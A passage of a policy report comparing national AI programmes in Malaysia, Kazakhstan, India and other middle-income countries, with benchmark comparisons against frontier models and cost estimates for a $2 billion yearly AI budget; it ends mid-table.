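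*AI's Political Impact* reports that residents of Johor, Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-centre hub, have also begun to object to data centres, and that there is similar opposition in Brazil and Mexico. It argues from these cases that AI sovereignty can hurt governments politically, since a government that has promised to build at home can't move the project abroad when neighbours protest. Johor fits that argument poorly, because most of its data centres are commercial and serve foreign users. It is better evidence that hosting has drawbacks too. A government can refuse other people's projects with little political damage, and Johor has turned down many applications. In November 2025 it stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water.

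Two newer Malaysian programmes go beyond hosting. In March 2025 the government agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training for 10,000 engineers. Taiwan bought a similar package from RCA, but its trainees could then practise in ITRI's factory. The government also set aside 2 billion ringgit in its 2026 budget for a "sovereign AI cloud". That is enough money to test whether Malaysian engineers can run such a system, so the choice of operator matters more than the number of chips.

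### Kazakhstan: a ministry, a machine and a model

Kazakhstan, with about 20 million people, has moved fastest. Its progress is easiest to follow in order.

- **December 2024:** A research institute at Nazarbayev University released KazLLM, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team started from Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and trained it further on Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish text.
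- **July 2025:** The government switched on a supercomputer, Alem.cloud, which it built with the Emirati company Presight and Nvidia's H200 chips.
- **September 2025:** President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev created a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, headed by a deputy prime minister.
- **November 2025:** The government announced a $2 billion agreement to buy more Nvidia chips.

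The team came before the machine, which is encouraging. The institute opened in 2019 and had spent five years on Kazakh speech and text, work that foreign companies had little reason to do well. Adapting Llama also let a small group produce a usable model without the data and compute needed to train one from scratch. Keun Lee recommends this sequence to latecomers, and KazLLM is a better example of it than most of the models India has funded.

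Kazakhstan's $2 billion agreement is almost twice the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, though Kazakhstan has about one-seventieth of India's population. The agreement also needs American export approval. Kazakhstan's researchers can't fill that much capacity, so most of it would have to serve foreign customers or stand idle. The new ministry promotes AI, runs the programme and reports on its success. Indonesia's aircraft maker had the same weakness, since its head was also the minister responsible. A deputy prime minister can get things built quickly, but the officials who report to one have little reason to publish bad news.

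### Other national programmes

| Country | Budget | Compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | No fixed sum; officials proposed a sovereign AI fund (August 2025) | Mostly private, including the telecoms group Indosat's Nvidia-based service (2024) | Draft roadmap open for comment (August 2025) |
| Viet Nam | New law provides for a national AI fund (December 2025) | The company FPT and Nvidia announced a $200 million centre (April 2024) | AI law passed, to take effect in March 2026 (December 2025) |
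| Türkiye | No single figure in the national strategy (August 2021) | A share of MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Spain (2023) | Action plan for 2024–2025 (July 2024) |
| Mexico | 6 billion pesos, about $330 million, for a supercomputer (November 2025) | 14,480 GPUs and 314 petaflops planned (November 2025) | Two years of building to begin in 2026 (November 2025) |
| South Africa | No single figure in the policy framework (August 2024) | Cassava, a private company, planned 3,000 Nvidia GPUs (March 2025) | Framework open for comment (August 2024) |

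Mexico was the only country in this group with a megaplan in the strict sense, with a budget, a target and an agency, and that plan was little more than a design. In the other countries, private companies supply most of the compute.

The number and type of chips would be a much better guide to a machine's power than the speed its government announces, because governments may count different kinds of arithmetic. Kazakhstan rates its machine at 2 exaflops, or 2,000 petaflops, six times the figure for the one Mexico plans. But Kazakhstan counted 16-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that AI uses, whereas supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic. An H200 does roughly thirty times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones. Two exaflops at 16 bits takes between 1,000 and 2,000 H200s, depending on whether the figure includes a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. Mexico plans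 at least seven times as many chips. India's government has ordered a machine of about 1.1 exaflops for a state data centre in Delhi, but its announcement didn't give the precision.

### Policies and actual positions

National strategies give a poor picture of where a country stands in the AI industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares strategies with industry positions for 47 countries and territories, using a list of 137 elements that AI needs, from helium to chip design. For each element, it records whether a firm headquartered in the country supplies it and whether anyone produces it on the country's territory. Viet Nam's own firms supply one element, but four are produced on its territory, including the packaging and testing of chips. Swiss firms supply nine elements, while one is produced in Switzerland.

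They then searched 117 policy documents for the same elements. Four elements accounted for about a third of all references: public subsidy and state investment, standards bodies, rules on where data is kept, and national datasets. A third of the 137 elements did not appear in any document. Governments write about what they can see in the finished product, such as language models, and neglect materials, packaging and networking equipment. For middle-income countries this is a missed opportunity, since packaging is the part of the chain where India, Malaysia and Viet Nam already have plants and workers.

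Liu and Turobov's comparison counts a position once whether it belongs to a small workshop or a world-leading company, so the totals measure breadth and are a poor guide to strength. They also warn that having a headquarters or factory in a country does not give its government control. India's policies name eight elements related to talent, but that count indicates how much officials care about skills, not how many skilled people there are.

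Governments count chips, students enrolled and projects approved, so neither the official records nor this comparison shows who has learned to do the work. India plans to support 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 master's students and 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, but it doesn't publish how many of the engineers who run the GPU pool trained in India, or how many would stay if the subsidy ended. Malaysia's approvals give the value of each investment. Kazakhstan names the foreign partner in its announcements but doesn't explain who maintains the machine. Historians of Taiwan's programme could count the 37 engineers who went to RCA and follow them to new companies. A government could collect the same information for AI at almost no cost.

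### The six questions for AI programmes

| Question | India | Brazil | Malaysia | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it absorb existing technology first? | Partly; foreign chips, but some models trained from scratch | Partly, through company projects | Hosting first; Arm licence from 2025 | Yes, by adapting Llama |
| Did it train people before it built? | Partly; researchers remain scarce | Partly; an established research base | Partly, in electronics | Yes, on a small scale |
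| Do its products face foreign competition? | Yes, foreign models are freely available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do failures lose support? | Not tested | Loans must be repaid | Private owners bear most losses | Not tested |
| Can firms get foreign parts and licences? | Yes, mostly American chips | Yes | Yes, under American rules | Yes, with American approval |
| Has funding lasted? | Budget halved in the third year | Planned to 2028 | Small public sums so far | Just over a year since the machine opened |

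The current programmes do much better on foreign parts and competition than the older ones did. No government in the table has repeated Brazil's computer policy by closing its market to foreign models, so people who dislike the national model can use another. India has also avoided the mistake it made with chips in 1976, when it put everything into one plant. It now has 20 teams, so the programme can continue even if it loses several.

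India, like some earlier programmes, has built supply ahead of demand. ICOT in Japan did the same with its logic machines, while South Korea avoided the problem because the state telephone company was waiting for the exchanges. The Indian government is the largest potential customer for models in Indian languages. Of the 190 GPU projects it had approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies. If those bodies turn their experiments into services that millions of people use, they will create the steady demand that the GPU suppliers lack. They would also be demanding local customers for the model builders, as Brazil's banks were for Itautec.

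Malaysia's pattern is the most likely to continue, because it needs no further government decision. Data centres bring construction work, rents and some technical jobs. The same approach in the Multimedia Super Corridor produced large sales but slow growth among local firms. Only the Arm agreement, the sovereign cloud and YTL's model depart from this pattern, and together they are small beside the 180 billion ringgit in Johor.

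## Benchmark tests: how models from middle-income countries compare with the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. If an Indian and an American model take the same benchmark, the scores show which does that kind of work better, regardless of what their developers spent. The result depends heavily on the questions. General benchmarks cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, mostly in English, while local benchmarks cover a country's languages, history, law or customs. A model trained on a lot of Indian text can lead on Indian questions but trail on physics.

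In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), the Indian model Sarvam-M, which has 24 billion parameters, scored 60% on Indian cultural knowledge. General-purpose models scored 10% to 30%, including Qwen 2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores are in exact tens, which suggests a short test, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one set to compare models of all ages is a mistake. Once most good models score above 90%, the remaining differences mean little and the leading developers move to harder tests. A country can therefore produce a model that scores very well on a test the leading developers no longer use.

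### How far China's best models trail

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so analysts often convert it into time by finding when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337 points. The American company Anthropic led with Claude Fable 5.2, at 368, and an earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before, which put China about three months behind on this measure.

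The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows until a Chinese company releases a better model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026. China leads in open-weight models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier in December. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight release, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it.

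Most other estimates of the gap are longer. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the gap for Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched frontier scores from six to seven months earlier on hacking and other cybersecurity skills.

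Much of the spread in results comes from the choice of test. In Agarwal and Jain's August 2026 comparison, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Kimi K3 had the highest score, 91.2%, on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. On SWE-bench Pro, which sets real software engineering tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 67.7%, compared with 79.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a much wider gap. The British and American testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the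 leading American models.

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese models trail the American frontier by three months on general tests and at least six on the hardest cybersecurity tasks. Some observers thought Kimi K3 had closed the gap. It beat the best American models of the time in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. The exploit tests are evidence against that, and the comparisons leave out the stronger models that American laboratories haven't released. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and other pressures could widen the lag to nine months.

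### What the Chinese state contributed

China is the only middle-income country near the frontier, so it is the obvious example for anyone who believes in state plans for AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to keep pace with the leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China has roughly kept to this timetable. But it is unclear how much the plan contributed, because the companies it favoured are mostly not the ones that succeeded with language models.

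Late in 2017 China's science ministry chose Baidu to lead in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. Alibaba is now among the leading developers of language models, a field the ministry had not assigned it. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own research, funded DeepSeek, while venture capital and large internet companies funded Moonshot. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had some state support. It grew out of Tsinghua University, a state institution, and later took money from funds run by city governments.

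China's national chip fund has raised nearly 690 billion yuan, more than $90 billion, in three rounds since 2014. It explains little of the Chinese laboratories' early success, since DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough, on Nvidia chips. The fund is better understood as a safeguard against losing access to American chips.

Universities probably mattered more. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 47% of the top researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 18% in the United States. Many had emigrated, but enough stayed or returned to staff several strong laboratories. CAISI (2025) noted a growing number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier, which would be impossible if only one or two teams had the skills. The state paid for most of this education and began expanding the universities in the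 late 1990s, long before it had an AI plan.

The state also kept foreign competitors out. China blocks many American internet services, and the leading American laboratories don't sell their models there, so domestic companies have a market of more than a billion internet users largely to themselves. This resembles Brazil's market reserve for computers, but the Chinese market is large enough for many strong rivals, and companies that publish their models' weights let developers everywhere compare those models with American ones. Government purchasing helped in at least one field, facial recognition. The economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that Chinese companies whose police contracts gave them access to more data went on to develop more commercial software.

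It is impossible to know for certain how much China's AI plan contributed to its models' high rankings, because nobody can observe China without the plan. On the available evidence, the universities and the closed market did more than the plan, and private investors chose the winning laboratories. High rankings also aren't proof that public money was well spent, as the example of China's shipyards shows. Other middle-income countries can copy the spending on universities, though the benefits take decades to appear. Almost none has a home market big enough to copy the rest.

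### India's models on general tests

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, has trained India's strongest models from scratch with chips that the IndiaAI Mission subsidised. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and so take less computation to run. Sarvam 30B uses 2.4 billion of its 32 billion parameters at a time, and Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion of its 106 billion. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the smaller model was trained on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion.

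From these figures, a common rule of thumb gives the computing needed for the main training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

By this rule, training Sarvam 105B took about 7 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-V3, released more than a year earlier, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times as many. The rule leaves out failed experiments and the later stages of training, which can require a lot of computation.

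Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) compared them with open-weight models in April. The table gives scores on its general index.

| Model | Developer's country | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam M (adapted from a French model) | India | 24 billion | 8 |
| Sarvam 30B | India | 32 billion | 12 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 106 billion | 18 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 106 billion | 23 |
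| Mistral Small 4 | France | Roughly 100 billion | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | Roughly 120 billion | 33 |

Sarvam 105B was better than GLM-4.5-Air at tasks that require a series of actions but much worse at command-line tasks, where it completed 1.5% of the hard ones and GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. It also tended to give wrong answers instead of admitting that it didn't know. The small number of parameters it uses at a time doesn't explain its low score, because gpt-oss-120B uses only about 5 billion, roughly half as many.

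Sarvam's own tables show a smaller gap. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, Sarvam 105B got 81.7 and gpt-oss-120B got 80.8. The gap is probably smaller mainly because the company's tables include many tests on which good models get similar scores. Agarwal and Jain, who work at India's national identity authority, found that frontier developers had stopped reporting the two tests on which Sarvam did best. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Sarvam 105B got 78.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 94.1. On BrowseComp, Sarvam 105B got 49.5, a little over half of Kimi K3's score.

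Another of their comparisons is probably unfair to Sarvam. It sets Sarvam 105B's score of 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, against 64.7 for Claude Opus 5, which used tools such as web search. Sarvam's page lists the 11.2 without mentioning tools, beside scores of 8.5 to 14.3 for older American and Chinese models, so Sarvam 105B seems to have been tested without them.

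Sarvam 105B was about a year behind the frontier when its weights came out in March 2026, even on GPQA Diamond, a test whose result the company chose to publish. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, had already scored 81.4 on that test. The lag was longer on harder tests.

Less is known about BharatGen. Its first model, PARAM-1, has 2.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on Hindi and English. Param2 has 17 billion, of which 2.4 billion are active, and covers 22 Indian languages. BharatGen has reported results on several Indian tests but no GPQA score, and its tests overlap little with Sarvam's. Of the 12 teams that the Mission had chosen by February 2026, Agarwal and Jain found broad results from Sarvam, limited ones from BharatGen and Avataar, and almost nothing from the other nine. Some of those nine may have good models that they haven't tested in public. The government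 could find out by requiring the teams it supports to publish scores on a few common tests.

### Scores in Indian languages

Sarvam built its models for Indian languages, so they should do best in those languages. The company wrote 110 questions, translated them into 22 languages, and used Google's Gemini 3 to pick the better of two models' answers. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average. Researchers outside the company have mostly found that other models beat Sarvam's, usually Gemma 4, an open-weight family from Google.

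*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) compares Sarvam 30B with a Gemma 4 model of 31 billion parameters on factual questions. Gemma scored higher in every language, by 17 to 28 points in the Indian ones, with the biggest gap in Hindi. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of what speakers imply beyond their literal words, the same Gemma model answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Sarvam 105B answered 77%. Gemma also translated better, although Google had given it no special training in Indian languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports that an AI judge gave Gemma's writing in Indian languages 3.96 and Sarvam 105B's 3.34. A model from Gnani AI, another of the Mission's teams, got 1.87.

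Gemma's 31-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters on every token and costs far more to run than Sarvam 30B, so the factual test is not a like-for-like comparison. But a smaller Gemma with about 4 billion active parameters scored 3.93 for writing, beating Sarvam 105B, which has more than twice as many active parameters.

Sarvam's main weakness seems to be general skill more than language. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests how well models turn questions into database queries. In English, Sarvam 105B got 20% right, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. In Hindi the scores were 15% and 49%. Both models scored about five points lower in Hindi, and Sarvam was already far behind in English.

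On 22 November the company released an upgraded model, Sarvam-105B-1711, whose average on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. On the company's measure of Indian-language ability, the score rose to 79.1 from 30.1 for the February version, which had won 90% of the earlier comparisons. A score on a company's own test depends greatly on how the company designed it. Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, reports that the upgrade is comparable with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, at a much lower price. Flash-Lite is a sensible target for a company selling to Indian businesses, though it is not a frontier model.

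### Brazil, Viet Nam and two regional projects

Developers in other middle-income countries have mostly aimed at a single language. In 2023 the Brazilian company Maritaca AI continued training Meta's open-weight LLaMA on Portuguese text, using at most 3% of the computing that the original training had needed. The largest version, the 65-billion-parameter Sabiá, matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of 14 Portuguese tests. The extra training helped mostly by adding knowledge about Brazil, and less by improving the model's grasp of Portuguese. In Viet Nam, the messaging company Zalo reported in 2024 that its 13-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4 on VMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge in Vietnamese. Zalo had helped write the test, and GPT-4 was by then more than a year old.

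Latam-GPT and SEA-LION serve many middle-income countries, but high-income countries lead both projects. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates Latam-GPT with partners across Latin America. It launched the model in February 2026 after further training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, at a reported cost of about $550,000. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION. These projects show that countries can pool text and costs, but they are weak evidence of what Indonesia or Peru could do alone, since much of the engineering experience accumulates in Singapore and Santiago.

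In 2023, AI Singapore started by training small models from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It built later versions on Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore, a rich and well-organised state with good engineers, thus decided that adapting other people's models was a better use of its money.

### Adapting a model or training one from scratch

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Agaram 2.5B*. They trained a Tamil model with 2.5 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens of text, more than half of it Tamil, and compared it with a small Gemma 4 model they had adapted with Tamil conversations.

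| Test | Agaram, from scratch | Gemma, adapted | Gemma, as Google released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Tamil (higher is better) | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.3 |
| Translation into English | 55.4 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| Usable replies to 50 everyday messages | 25 | 34 | 23 |

Agaram translated better, but the adapted Gemma was better at conversation. If the two were equally good at conversation, a difference that large would still arise about 6% of the time. Agaram's most common mistakes were factual. For example, when asked how a shadow forms, it explained how clouds form. Agaram's lead in translation is partly due to better data. Kumaresan and colleagues improved their translation examples after adapting Gemma and used the improved versions only for Agaram.

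Training a model from scratch cost the team more than adapting Gemma. The whole project cost about $13,900, including an earlier, unreleased model, and most of the rented computing went on training from scratch. Adapting Gemma took one pass through the data on a single desktop machine. But the adapted model also relies on training that Google paid for and the team got free. This is the main economic argument for adaptation, and it becomes stronger each time a company publishes better weights.

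By a rough calculation, the 7 × 10²³ operations used to train Sarvam 105B would be enough to continue training DeepSeek-V3, a much bigger model with published weights, on more than 3 trillion further tokens. Kumaresan and colleagues estimate that only 16 to 19 billion tokens of native Tamil text exist in usable form, so a team adapting the bigger model would run out of good local text long before it ran out of computing power. Kazakhstan's KazLLM was trained on about 150 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the text used to train the Llama model it started from.

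Sarvam M, which Sarvam adapted from a French model, scored 8, while its later models, trained from scratch, scored 12 and 18. The later models are also newer, and Sarvam 105B is much bigger, so these scores don't show that training from scratch works better. By the time Sarvam released the 105B model, anyone could have downloaded gpt-oss-120B, which scored 33, and trained it on more Hindi. That would probably have given India a better general model for less money. Avataar AI adapted an existing model in this way when it built its video generator, Varya, from Alibaba's Wan 2.2.

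Training from scratch still has advantages. A team can design its own tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. Agaram's uses 1.55 tokens per Tamil word and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 uses 9.44, so Qwen can fit much less Tamil into the text it reads at once. The team also knows exactly what its model learned from, which helps with copyright and lets it check whether test questions were in the training text. Above all, its engineers learn to do the whole job. A government that wants a useful model should usually adapt an existing one. If it wants engineers who could carry on without new foreign releases, it can reasonably train a small model from scratch and should budget for that as education.

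### What the scores leave out

Benchmark scores don't show whether anyone uses a model. A hospital choosing one also considers price, speed, privacy and technical support. Sarvam's upgrade does well on some of these. The compressed version runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a bank can keep its customers' records on its own machine. Sarvam has also begun selling access to foreign models that it hosts, and critics accuse it of abandoning its original purpose. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the service doesn't conflict with training its own models. If customers mostly choose the foreign models, their choices will be better evidence of Sarvam's standing than benchmark scores.

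Benchmark scores also don't show how much a team has learned. NVIDIA, the American chip maker, reports that its engineers helped to build Sarvam's models and that the training used its software. Taiwan's engineers learned from RCA in much the same way, so this help isn't a bad sign in itself. It matters more whether Sarvam needs less help with its next model. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that the company has announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, which should provide a test. Sarvam went from adapting a French model to training a larger one in under a year, which already suggests real progress.

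A lead in a local language may also be temporary. *Inspect India Evals* compared Sarvam-M with models that included Qwen 2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, released in 2024 and early 2025. The newer Gemma 4 beats Sarvam's later models on most Indian-language tests. *IndicIFEval* (2026) measures how well models follow precise instructions in 14 Indian languages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 90% in those languages and 95% in English, which leaves little room for a specialist local model to do better. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model, got 80% and 92%, so cheap models still lose more accuracy outside English.

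The local advantage seems likely to last longest in speech and in languages with few speakers and little text. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) measures the share of words that speech-to-text systems get wrong. In Hindi, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the Indian systems all got about 14% wrong. In Konkani, spoken by a few million people on India's west coast, Gemini got 81% wrong and the best Indian system 54%. Both Konkani error rates are too high for most uses, and the Konkani test contained only about eleven minutes of audio. Recording more Konkani would cost very little compared with a large training run, but few foreign companies have a commercial reason to pay for it.

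## Cost models: what a middle-income budget buys in AI

Sarvam trained its largest model with far less computing power than DeepSeek used. A government with a bigger budget than India's could do better, but how much better depends on the price of chips and electricity and on how fast the leading companies' spending grows.

### What the frontier costs

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The World Bank's projection of $775 billion counted Oracle instead of SpaceX. Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion. The four biggest spenders will invest nearly three times as much as they did two years ago (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

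This growth could stop. In the third quarter, all five except Microsoft invested more than their operations brought in. But Amazon and Google have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely for the four biggest.

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that studies data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW) and has the computing power of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had the equivalent of 100,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that price, Colossus 2 would have cost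 about $55 billion.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold each year since 2020. They estimate that a training programme in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a frontier model in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion.

### A budget of $2 billion a year

Suppose a country with a GDP of $2 trillion, roughly the size of Brazil's, spends 0.1% of it on AI every year. That is $2 billion, about two and a half times the yearly average in Brazil's national plan and nine times the IndiaAI Mission's. The five American companies invest that much in less than a day. The table shows alternative ways to spend one year's budget.

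| Use | What $2 billion buys | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | 45 MW, with chips equal to 54,000 H100s | 3.6% of Colossus 2 |
| Training on those chips for three months | 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations | About 240 times the training of Sarvam 105B |
| Running models on those chips | 10,000 tokens a day for 230 million people | More than Brazil's population |
| Renting H100s at India's price | 152,000 chips for one year | 10% of Colossus 2, with nothing left afterwards |
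| Computing for adapting an open-weight model | More than 50,000 attempts at $35,000 each | Far more than any country has text or engineers for |

At $44 billion per gigawatt, $2 billion buys a data centre of about 45 MW, assumed here to have as many chips per megawatt as Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which would put the data centre's share of Colossus 2 between 2.6% and 5.1%. If the government built the same amount every year for four years, it would have about 180 MW, while Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

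**Training.** An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. The country's cluster could therefore train a model with about 50 times the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, so the country has enough money to train a good model. But it could not afford a frontier model. If chips last four years, a three-month run on the whole of Colossus 2 would use up about $2.3 billion of hardware, more than the country's budget for the year. A three-month run on the country's own cluster would use up about $85 million.

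Renting would help in theory. At about $1.50 an hour, the price of an H100 in India's public pool, $2 billion would rent about 600,000 chips for three months, or two-fifths of Colossus 2. But India's pool has only 38,231 GPUs. A country renting 600,000 would have to find an American or Chinese company willing to give up that much of its own capacity, and that company would control the project's timing.

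**Buying or renting.** Over four years, buying supplies 215,000 chip-years and renting supplies 152,000, so owning is cheaper only if the chips are busy more than about 70% of the time. This comparison leaves out electricity (about $40 million a year) and repairs, which would raise the break-even point, and the value of a building that outlasts its chips, which would lower it. If the chips last six years, as Google expects of its servers, the break-even point falls to about 47%. Users of India's pool were running only 22% of the chips that companies had committed, so a government that expects similar demand should rent.

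**Inference.** The estimate for running models assumes that each chip writes 1,000 tokens a second when serving many people at once and is busy half the time. If each person uses 10,000 tokens a day, or several long answers, the hardware and electricity would cost a little over $2 per person a year. This result depends heavily on how people use the models. A software agent that works all day can use a million tokens, and at that rate the same cluster could serve only 2.3 million users. As governments move from chatbots to agents, inference could take most of the budget.

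**Adaptation.** KazLLM's developers used about 150 billion tokens of text. Continuing to train DeepSeek-V3 on that much text would take about 3.3 × 10²² operations, or 23,000 hours on an H100, which gives the $35,000 figure. A small team would run its chips less efficiently and need many attempts, but even a hundred attempts at that price would cost less than 0.2% of the budget. Skilled people and good local text are the scarce inputs. A quarter of the budget would pay 10,000 engineers $50,000 a year each, but most middle-income countries don't have that many engineers to hire.

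### Why cheap electricity isn't enough

A country with cheap power might hope to earn back the cost of its data centres by selling computing abroad. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries. Each country's cost of producing computing depends on its electricity, climate, construction costs and hardware. Lokshin corrects for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are. In the model, customers buy wherever the delivered price is lowest, and each country can sell only as much as its capacity allows.

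The delivered price of computing includes the cost of production, a cost for delay and a sovereignty premium. Delay makes inference from a distant data centre less valuable but doesn't affect training, so customers can train models anywhere. The sovereignty premium is an extra cost buyers add to reflect their distrust of the country where the computing happens.

Hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost of a unit of computing, and chips cost about the same everywhere. If a typical producer's cost is $100, a country that halved its non-hardware costs could produce for $95. But if foreign buyers added 6% to that price because they distrusted the country, they would treat it as $100.70 and buy from the typical producer. In Lokshin's results, production costs differ between countries by only 12% to 20%, and distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all the exports that cheap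 producers might have had.

Borrowing costs also matter more than electricity costs. Lokshin estimates that a locally financed operator paying 10 percentage points more for capital than large companies in rich countries spends about $0.29 more per GPU-hour. That is roughly four times the gap in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers and nearly a fifth of the hourly H100 price in India's pool. The estimate is plausible, since 10 points of extra interest on $25,000 of equipment comes to $2,500 a year, or about $0.29 an hour.

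Investment patterns fit the model. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer, but it has 5 MW of data centres and has attracted almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing countries and rank in the middle on cost. Most customers are in high-income countries. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* estimates that these countries bought 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, and upper-middle-income countries 14%. In *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure*, another World Bank paper, Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues (2026) also conclude that trade in cloud services depends on institutions, skilled people and risk as well as on the usual sources of cost advantage.

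Lokshin's figures are less reliable than the reasoning. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows that several inputs, including data-centre capacity and power-grid reliability, are Lokshin's own estimates. The sovereignty premium is even harder to measure, because buyers rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a supplier. But the main result holds even if the premium is small, since the cost differences are so narrow.

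The narrow range of costs is more encouraging for countries that want computing for their own use. Producing it at home costs at most about a fifth more than in the cheapest country, if chips cost the same everywhere and the operator can borrow on similar terms and keep the machines busy. A government might reasonably pay that much for control over its computing.

### Why speed matters most to American investors

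The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, modelled the same kind of investment but emphasised a different obstacle. Its paper *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the lifetime value of a 100 MW data centre to a large technology company in each of ten countries. In the United States, that value would be about $10 billion. The table shows how much various setbacks would reduce it.

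| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
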